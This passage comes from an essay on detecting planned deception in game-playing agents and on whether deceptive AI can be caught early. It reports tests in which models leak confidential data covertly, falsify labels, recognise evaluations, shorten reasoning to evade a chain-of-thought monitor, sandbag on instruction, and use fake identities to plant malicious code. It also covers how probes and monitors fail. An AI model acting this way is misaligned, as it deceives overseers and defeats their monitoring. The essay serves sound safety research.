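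*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the planning mechanism itself, including the channels that carry box movements. On a 40 by 40 level, the original network's plan faded and could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares, so the agent failed the level.

The evidence for learned planning in Sokoban is good. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents generally learn to plan.

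### Looking ahead in chess

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied its policy network without the search. The network is a transformer, the type used in language models, and it treats the 64 squares much as those models treat the words in a text. Even without search, it is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

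In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White then mates with a rook on h4. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should affect that choice. The researchers tested this with activation patching. They changed the position slightly so that the best move was different, ran the network on the changed position, and copied the activations for one square into a run on the original.

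The researchers did this for 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations for the square of White's second move had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 per cent. Replacing those for the most influential ordinary square in each puzzle was equivalent to cutting it only to about 37 per cent. The researchers also found an attention head, a component that moves information between squares, that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. A probe predicted the square of the later move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for probes on an untrained copy of the network.

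The work left open whether Leela compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 positions with two continuations that were about equally good. Disturbing the activations for the later move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, so it seems to weigh alternatives. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though they were weak by then. The effects varied greatly with the type of position. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

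For a study of deception, the opponent's reply is the important part of a line of play, and it is the part for which the chess evidence is weakest. Jenner and colleagues found that the square of the reply was not unusually important. Cruz could decode the opponent's moves from the activations, but found no significant direct effect on the network's choice when the reply went to a different square from the other moves in the line.

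Leela may still take the opponent's replies into account. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may have been too obvious to matter, or that patching was the wrong test. If an intervention stops the network from accounting for the opponent's best defence, it won't rate the first move any lower, so it should still choose that move.

### A solution that the network finds and rejects

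Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that Leela often doesn't follow a plan found in its network. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output stage to its earlier layers to show which move would rank highest at each layer.

These preferences can change several times. In one puzzle, the network favoured queen moves at first, then captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and only at the end the winning knight sacrifice. In 8,648 other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. Look-ahead in these puzzles worked much as it does in puzzles that Leela solves. The later moves of the winning line could still be decoded and still affected the output.

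Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3 per cent involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers are biased towards safe play. When they steered the network away from this bias, it recovered 71.7 per cent of the solutions.

Leela's value estimates don't reveal this. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network estimated a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move it chose. When a planner picks the most valuable move, a higher value for a deceptive move helps to explain its choice. But when a network produces its policy and its values separately, the two can disagree, so an observer can't assume that the values explain the choice.

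A probe might find a bluff among the lines of play a network is considering even when the network is about to make an honest move. To conclude that the network intended to bluff, an observer would also have to show that the bluff determined its move.

### Beliefs are harder to label than moves

Sokoban has no other player to deceive. Chess has an opponent, but both players see the whole board, and Leela learned from games against opponents about as strong as itself. The closest chess experiment to a test of deception would use the bots from the third section that start a piece down and learn to exploit human mistakes. A researcher could probe a bot for the mistake it predicts, change that prediction to the correct reply, and see whether the bot stops setting the trap.

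Even this would only reveal a predicted reply. A representationalist would also require the network to estimate what the other player believes. The Sokoban and chess studies looked for moves, not beliefs.

Beliefs are harder to study because a probe needs correct answers to learn from. Bush and colleagues got their correct answers by watching what the agent did next. A game record includes the opponent's actions but not the opponent's beliefs, so researchers have to reconstruct those beliefs from what the opponent could see.

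Researchers also have to check that the network computed the belief itself. Ataraxos, for example, receives a rough estimate of its opponent's knowledge as input, so a probe that recovered this estimate from the activations would only have found information the programmers supplied.

Another option is to build an agent with an explicit model of other players' beliefs, so an observer would know where to find it. *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Moreno, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) describes such agents, including some that model beliefs about beliefs. They beat model-free agents of equal capacity, and those that modelled beliefs about beliefs beat those with simpler models. The results suggest that ordinary training does not capture all the benefit of modelling beliefs, but they don't show that ordinary agents have no such models.

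### Did AlphaStar feint?

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, is a well-known example of an agent said to have learned to feint. In StarCraft, two players build armies and fight on a map that each can only partly see. Park and colleagues write in *AI Deception* that AlphaStar's game data show it sending forces to an area as a distraction, with no intention of attacking there. Their source is a 2019 Vox article.

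DeepMind's own accounts offer little evidence that AlphaStar feinted. The 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, doesn't mention feints. The nearest thing in it is a strategy of sacrificing two flying units, called Oracles, to disrupt the opponent's workers and economy, and such a raid need not mislead anyone. The main text of the later research paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues), doesn't describe a feint either. AlphaStar may well have feinted, but the claim about its intentions goes beyond what a game record can show.

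The professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz carried out the best-documented distraction in AlphaStar's matches when he flew a couple of units into its base during an exhibition match. According to The Escapist, the units were not a serious threat, but AlphaStar turned its whole army around to deal with them. MaNa flew them away when the army arrived and brought them back once it had left. Distracting an opponent can clearly help a player win at StarCraft, so an agent that learns from wins and losses could pick up the habit without ever planning a distraction.

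Suppose an enemy army stands in the centre of the map, and an immediate attack on the right wins 50 per cent of games. If the agent first sends a few units to the left, the enemy army follows them 70 per cent of the time. The attack on the right then wins 80 per cent of games if the army followed and 40 per cent if it stayed. Sending the units first therefore wins 68 per cent of games (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4).

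Training would reinforce the habits of sending a few units left when the enemy is in the centre and attacking on the right once those units have arrived. Each habit responds only to the current position. Together they would mislead opponents as reliably as a planned feint, even though nothing in the agent's network has to represent the coming attack or the enemy's mistake when it sends the first units.

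AlphaStar's training could have produced such habits. Its value function, which helped determine which actions to reinforce, used information from the opponent's side during training. In a simplified test, using this information raised the average win rate from 22 to 82 per cent. It also meant the value function could respond to an enemy army leaving its post even when AlphaStar's own units couldn't see it. The finished policy would keep the resulting habit without having that information.

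AlphaStar may also have copied feints from people. Vinyals and colleagues first trained it to imitate human games, and later penalised it for departing from what it had learned from them. If human players often sent a few units to one side before attacking on the other, AlphaStar could have learned to do the same before it had ever won a game that way.

The network could still be planning, because it has a memory that runs through the whole game. DeepMind says that after every frame the network predicts the expected sequence of actions for the rest of the game, but the policy in the research paper chooses one action at a time, and it is unclear whether the network represents the later ones. To find out, researchers would have to examine its activations, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent.

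### What probes can miss, and what they can invent

When the first units go left, a probe could predict AlphaStar's attack on the right even if the network were purely reactive and had not planned the attack. In the example above, the attack always follows the movement to the left, so the probe could simply learn this connection.

A baseline probe on the visible board reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The network combines facts about the current position in ways that a simple probe on the board can't, and these combinations may predict the future better than the board does without being part of a plan. Bush and colleagues therefore needed interventions as well as probes.

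A failed probe is also inconclusive. Linear probes find only what a network stores in a simple form. For instance, in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), probes with an extra layer decoded characters' beliefs more accurately overall than linear ones. Researchers may also look in the wrong place. Jenner and colleagues' probe compares the activations of pairs of squares, a design based on an attention head they had already found. Without that clue, someone might have tried single squares and found much less. The network may also use a concept that nobody thought to test, such as how many more moves a secret will stay hidden.

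Averages can also hide a plan that a network makes only in certain positions. Cruz found that the importance of later moves depended heavily on the pattern of captures, and feints may be much rarer than captures.

### How to test for a planned feint

The Generals.io agent from the first section would suit such a test, because its game takes place on a grid, like Sokoban, but has an opponent and hidden armies. Researchers with access to the network could proceed as follows:

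1. Collect games in which the agent sends a small force to one side and then attacks on the other, along with games in which a similar first move leads to a real attack on the same side.
2. Train probes to predict, for each cell, the direction in which the agent will next move a large army out of it. Apply them when the small force sets off, before the opponent has responded, and compare them with probes on the visible board and on an untrained network.
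3. Train another probe to predict where the opponent will move its army.
4. Train a third to predict where the opponent expects the attack. The same network can play both sides, so the researchers could first decode this expectation from the opponent's copy and then check whether the agent's own activations contain it.

The fourth step needs positions in which the opponent's reply doesn't match its belief, such as when it expects an attack on the left but has no army to send there. It also needs positions in which the opponent is right about the attack. Without both kinds, the probe might be reading the expected reply or the agent's own plan.

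The researchers would then alter the activations these probes had identified. As a control, they would use random vectors of the same size. Suppose the agent normally sends a small force left and attacks on the right. Three kinds of agent should react differently.

| Change to the activations | Agent that plans around the opponent's belief | Agent that plans around the opponent's reply only | Agent with a learned habit |
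|---|---|---|---|
| Main attack moves from right to left | Sends the small force right | Sends the small force right | Still sends it left |
| Predicted reply changes from following to staying | Drops the feint | Drops the feint | Still feints |
| Opponent's expected belief changes from left to right | Drops the feint | Still feints | Still feints |

The first row is the most useful test of planning. If moving the main attack to the left made the agent send its small force to the right, the agent must have chosen the decoy to suit the attack, which two separate habits could not do. The third row tests whether the agent also uses an estimate of what the opponent believes.

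The researchers should check the result without changing the activations, by placing an enemy cell next to the main army so that the opponent can see the army. If the agent feints to hide its attack, it should then feint less often, and an enemy cell placed elsewhere should have less effect.

If none of the changes had any effect, the agent might be acting from habit, or the probes might have found the wrong activations. The test should also include positions in which the probes detect a feint that the agent doesn't play. If these were common, as forgotten puzzles are in Leela, an alarm based on the probes alone would go off for many feints that the agent had considered and rejected.

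## What does this mean for the hope of catching deception early?

Many people who worry about deceptive AI systems hope that the first ones will deceive badly, so that developers notice and fix the problem while little is at stake. The hope rests on four premises:

1. Early deceivers will be clumsy.
2. Their deception will leave traces that people can read.
3. People will read those traces in time.
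4. The lessons will carry over to more capable systems.

The debate over these premises has mostly been about language models or imagined future systems. Game-playing agents allow a more concrete test, because they already mislead opponents, and researchers know a good deal about how they do it.

### Are early deceivers clumsy?

The optimists hope to avoid what the philosopher Nick Bostrom described as a treacherous turn. In the summary given by LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn*, an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own values once nobody can stop it. Until then, it has reason to seem friendly because its operators could shut it down or change its goals.

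The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He argued that for a system with limited computing power, having human values will be "much easier than learning to fake them", because a web of lies soon gets complicated. His claim covers systems that are taught consistently as they grow to human-level intelligence, and he allows that it may be truer of some designs than others. A post co-written by Stuart Armstrong turns the argument into a prediction, called the sordid stumble, that an AI with bad values will reveal them before it can deceive people about them.

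In the war game from the second section, deception takes less work than honesty. An honest signaller has to base its action on its own strength, while the deceptive one defends every time. The Simple Deviator also does less than the honest Diplomacy agent, because it ignores the contract when choosing its orders. Goertzel has in mind the much larger task of keeping up a web of lies, which neither of these deceptive agents needs to do. CICERO fits his argument better, since its poor estimates of how much lying would hurt it in the long run were one reason its developers gave up on deception.

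Even if there is a clumsy stage, it may end before anyone looks. In the training example from Kuhn's poker, the first player bluffed with every Jack for only one round. People who met DeepNash online played a trained agent that already bluffed well. The Learned Deviator's opponents saw a long run of kept contracts followed by a well-timed betrayal. Only the researchers who tested its thresholds saw less successful versions.

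*Preparing for a warning shot* gives another reason to expect early mistakes. Developers retrain and replace models often, so a model that expects to lose its current values before it is strong enough to take over may make "clumsy or partial attempts". The same applies to the Learned Deviator. If its games had ended on turn 20, waiting until turn 82 to betray others would have been useless. The agent could have betrayed them early, when they could still punish it, or kept its word throughout.

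OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra, released in September, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, leaked the same confidential figures in a conference recap. Sol used subtle methods such as acrostics and image metadata, while Astra usually put the figures in conspicuous encoded comments. According to OpenAI, Astra was worse at hiding the leak but no less inclined to hide it. Since Astra is the newer and more capable model, this result suggests that skill at deception may not grow in step with general ability.

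Another result in the same document looks more like the optimists' prediction. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave both models a simulated research task. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, a problem that would be hard to miss, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. But in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do, Astra's reasoning showed that it knew it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. In *AI safety seems hard to measure*, Holden Karnofsky calls this difficulty the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean because he hid his drug use so well.

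### Traces without words

An agent leaves a readable trace, even without words, if its choice depends on something an observer can find, understand and change. The replies that a minimax planner predicts meet this condition, and so do the values that a Conditional Deviator compares before it breaks a deal.

In this respect, a planner's numbers can be better evidence than written reasoning. Resetting a partner's predicted compliance changes only that prediction and whatever the planner calculates from it, while adding a sentence to a prompt may change more than one fact, as in the GPT-4 example. The effect of the reset can be measured exactly, apart from any random sampling in the planner.

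The numbers still need interpretation, and more logging would not always help. The tied values in Kuhn poker and the scores from CICERO's value filter don't show whether the agent intends to deceive, because the agent never computes the quantity that would show this.

Learned networks may also replace readable planners. DeepNash plays Stratego without a search that an observer could rerun. Search made Ataraxos stronger, so a readable planner doesn't have to weaken an agent, but the Ataraxos network also plays well without search. If a later network played as well without search as with it, a developer who cared only about winning would have no reason to keep the planner.

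### What language models write down

Most current language models that solve hard problems write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call it a "unique opportunity" for safety because a second program can read the text and flag signs of an intent to misbehave.

A model's written reasoning may reveal its plans for two reasons. First, a standard transformer passes information through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again, so a long enough calculation has to pass through the text. Second, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't have to. Models that exploited flaws in their tasks have written phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

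A game planner is readable too because it has to predict replies to choose a move, but it does this for every move, however easy. A language model needs to write out its reasoning only when a task is too hard to do without it, and a simple lie may not be. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that a model might write down harmless reasoning and keep the incriminating part in its activations. Training a model against any detector can also weaken the detector, because the model may learn to avoid detection instead of giving up the behaviour.

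*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the text, separately from coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning needed for the answer. CICERO's intents are legible but have poor coverage, because they list orders without the reasons for them.

OpenAI's results for Astra suggest that coverage is shrinking. In the tests, a second model, the monitor, answers questions about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced Astra's answer. The monitor receives either the chain of thought alone, the actions and final outputs alone, or everything. OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how much the monitor could learn from the chain of thought. Most of the decrease came from shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence, and some chains of thought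 were empty or nearly empty.

The gap mostly closed at longer lengths. In one set of health questions, however, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the rationale in its chain of thought seemed independent of that opinion. A reader would have found the text clear but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

Astra could also complete many more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor would read its chain of thought, Astra sometimes shortened the text enough to evade the monitor. When instructed to underperform, it could also do so without detection.

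OpenAI offers some reassurance. Its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that told Astra to evade, and it found no sign of reasoning hidden within ordinary text. That suggests Astra can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little written reasoning. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, although part of this improvement came from clumsy hiding and flaws in the tests. *Astra is hard to monitor* is more pessimistic and predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably no longer serve its present function in a year. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accepts that the results show a need for auditing methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

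Design changes could further reduce the need for text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes "recurrent depth", a looped design in which some of the model's reasoning steps are not in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, one of Korbak's co-authors, criticised the original report for causing undue alarm and said OpenAI had limited the design. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but that statement doesn't cover how much Astra can do without a chain of thought.

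The Sokoban agent from the previous section also develops its plan without any text. Researchers could still read the plan, but they knew what to look for and had a correct answer for every square of the board. They would have no such answers for a language model's plan to deceive its developer.

### Probes for lies

If the text becomes less informative, developers can examine the model's activations. Lies are easier to label in language models than in games, because a researcher can ask a model about facts it knows and compare its answers with the truth. So far, detecting lies from activations has produced excellent results in some tests and poor results in others.

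*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports a score of 0.999 for a probe on a small model with clean data. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. The researchers then tested how fragile such probes are by having models answer in other styles, including those of a pirate, a child and a robot. They also trained some probes on four of the eight styles and tested them on the rest, to see whether broader training would make them less fragile.

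Many of these tests are open to the objection that the researcher told the model what lie to tell. *Rift* (2026) describes a bluffing game that avoids this. The model can answer a question correctly but wins if the user comes to believe something false, and it makes up its own lie. Two small models produced 24 and 11 suitable lies, and a measure of their activations was higher for every lie than for a truthful answer about the same fact. Telling the models to hide their deception did not help them hide it.

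With only 35 lies, a perfect result is compatible with a true success rate of about 90 per cent. The models also lied when told to mislead an opponent and told the truth when told to help a teammate, so the measure may partly reflect the difference between these instructions. DeepNash learned to bluff without being told to mislead. A language model that learned deception through rewards might likewise lack the signal that an explicit instruction produces.

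Other studies found that probes work less well on new kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes an earlier probe that was trained on simple facts but also detected models that concealed insider trading or underperformed on safety tests. With its default prompts, the same kind of probe did poorly on more varied collections of lies. *AgentDecept* (2026) therefore treats falsification, concealment and equivocation as separate targets, and cites research that warns against treating a probe's score as a direct measure of a model's beliefs. If concealment needs its own probe in language models, a probe for DeepNash's bluffs may not detect a piece that DeepNash keeps hidden.

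### Is there a planner or a value estimate to find?

Unlike CICERO, a general-purpose language model has no component built to compare plans. The chess network Leela, a transformer, learned to look ahead, but it does so with the same layers and attention heads it uses for the rest of its play. Researchers can disrupt this look-ahead but can't take it out and rerun it with a different opponent. Any planning a language model does may be spread out in a similar way and divided between its activations and the text it writes.

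The evidence for something like a value estimate is better. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model would end up with a correct answer. The probe could do this using less than 1 per cent of the neurons in a layer, even before the model began its answer. The researchers then switched off the top 1 per cent of these neurons, one layer at a time, in a model that normally solved 75.2 per cent of a set of maths problems.

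| Neurons switched off | Average accuracy over four layers |
|---|---|
| "Value neurons" found by the probe | 20.3% |
| The same number chosen at random | 74.6% |
| Neurons found by a probe for the next word | 76.4% |

When the researchers switched off value neurons in one layer, accuracy on two tests of factual recall hardly changed, so the neurons seem to matter for reasoning in particular. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because some of the chosen neurons may only have unusually large activations, and switching those neurons off could disrupt the model for other reasons.

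Even if the finding holds, the estimate only predicts success on a problem with a right answer, while an observer looking for deception would want to compare the value of a lie with the value of the truth. The observer could add an honest reply to one copy of a conversation and a deceptive reply to another, then read the estimate after each, much as CICERO's value filter scores candidate messages. The observer would first have to show that the neurons track whatever the model is trying to achieve in that conversation. They would also have to show that the values determine the reply, because Leela often plays one move while giving another a higher value.

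### Access to CICERO and what people did with it

Meta's researchers could store CICERO's intents and filter scores, yet Park and colleagues reported its deceptions from published messages. Internal records still matter, since the messages alone couldn't settle whether the promise to England was insincere. But the episode shows that access to those records achieves little until researchers know what to look for. CICERO's developers had tested whether its messages contradicted its current orders, while Park and colleagues read whole conversations to find cases in which a player relied on CICERO and suffered for it.

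Wongkamjan and colleagues' work is a similar case, because they used the intents they logged to measure persuasion rather than honesty. In both cases, the question stayed open without anyone having to hide anything.

An optimist could reply that CICERO played a board game, and that developers would look harder if real harm were possible. OpenAI's practice supports this. Automated monitors now check all of Astra's work with tools, including its training runs, whether or not anyone is suspicious. Inside the company, they alert people who can stop the work.

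Deception may be rare, in which case most of the alarms from constant checking could be false. Suppose a monitor had caught all 17 of the runs in which Astra falsified labels and raised a false alarm in only 1 per cent of the other 9,983. It would have flagged about 117 runs, about 100 of them wrongly. A monitor that required stronger evidence would raise fewer false alarms but might resemble CTRL-D, which was nearly always right when it flagged a lie but missed three quarters of the lies. Korbak and colleagues point out that false alarms do little harm when a developer can simply have the model try again. They are a greater burden when a person has to decide whether a model intended to deceive.

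Catching deception early also depends on when the evidence appears. A Conditional Deviator compares betrayal with compliance before it submits its orders, so an operator could check that comparison automatically and block the betrayal. Park and colleagues could read CICERO's messages only after the games were over. A chain of thought can provide early warning only if the monitor reads it before the action takes effect.

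### Will the lessons carry over?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to the more pessimistic Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but argues that they can learn from experiments and failures before then. There is already some evidence for his view, since OpenAI introduced strict controls on training and evaluation after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

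Karnofsky calls his objection the King Lear problem, after Shakespeare's king, who misjudged how his daughters would treat him once he had given them power. An AI that behaves well while people are in control may behave differently when they are not. The Learned Deviator is built this way, since one of its two thresholds measures how well the other players can retaliate. Someone who studied 80 turns of its play would have concluded that it was honest, but reading its code would have immediately revealed both thresholds and made it possible to test the agent in positions where nobody could punish it.

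This is a good argument for studying internals as well as behaviour, but the methods may not transfer. Replacing a weak opponent with a perfect one exposes a trap in minimax, but this only works on a planner whose opponent can be replaced. Probes for the Sokoban agent's plan need a board. Even among game-playing agents, researchers can't repeat the tests on DeepNash, because its code no longer works. A method for reading a language model's chain of thought can become less useful with the next model, as OpenAI found with Astra.

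The questions used to study game-playing agents apply to language models better than the tools do. For example, an observer can ask whether a language model would still choose the same action if the other party's reply were fixed. In one of the UK institute's simulated cybersecurity tests, Astra created fake identities and made legitimate contributions to a project to win trust for malicious code. A researcher could guarantee from the start that the code would be accepted and see whether Astra still made the legitimate contributions. If it didn't, it had probably made them to win trust. The result would be less certain than in the war game, because Astra might also react to how strange the new situation was.

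Developers also need time to apply what they learn, and a fast takeoff would leave them fewer generations of models on which to test a method before people had to rely on it. Christiano has defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. According to a second-hand report from a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, Christiano now considers a slow takeoff only 40 per cent likely.

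### What remains of the optimistic argument

The argument is weakest as a prediction that deception will become apparent. Deceptive policies can be simpler than honest ones, an agent can become skilled within a few days of training, and its developers may keep records for years without making the comparison that would reveal deception. With language models, a capable system may also write down less of its reasoning than its predecessor did.

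Developers can still catch some deception early if an agent's choices depend on predictions, values or text that an observer can understand and change, and if someone checks these before the agent acts. A skilled Conditional Deviator is as easy to query as a poor one, because both have to calculate the gain from betrayal. Early detection also doesn't require the agent to use language, which is the main reason for optimism that game agents add to the debate.

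Critics can reply that the condition will not hold for the systems that matter most. General-purpose models have no separate planner, and adding one could produce a system like CICERO, whose plan was readable but whose dialogue model could still contradict it. Supporters can answer that even a partial record is useful, and that it would have been useful to store the plan behind each of CICERO's promises.

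Even then, a clean record would be weak evidence that an agent is honest. Korbak and colleagues make the same point about chains of thought, since a model that doesn't need to write down its reasoning can misbehave without visible signs. A developer can therefore stop a system because of a suspicious trace, but needs other evidence before trusting one whose traces look clean. OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", which it has not yet specified, unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour generalises.
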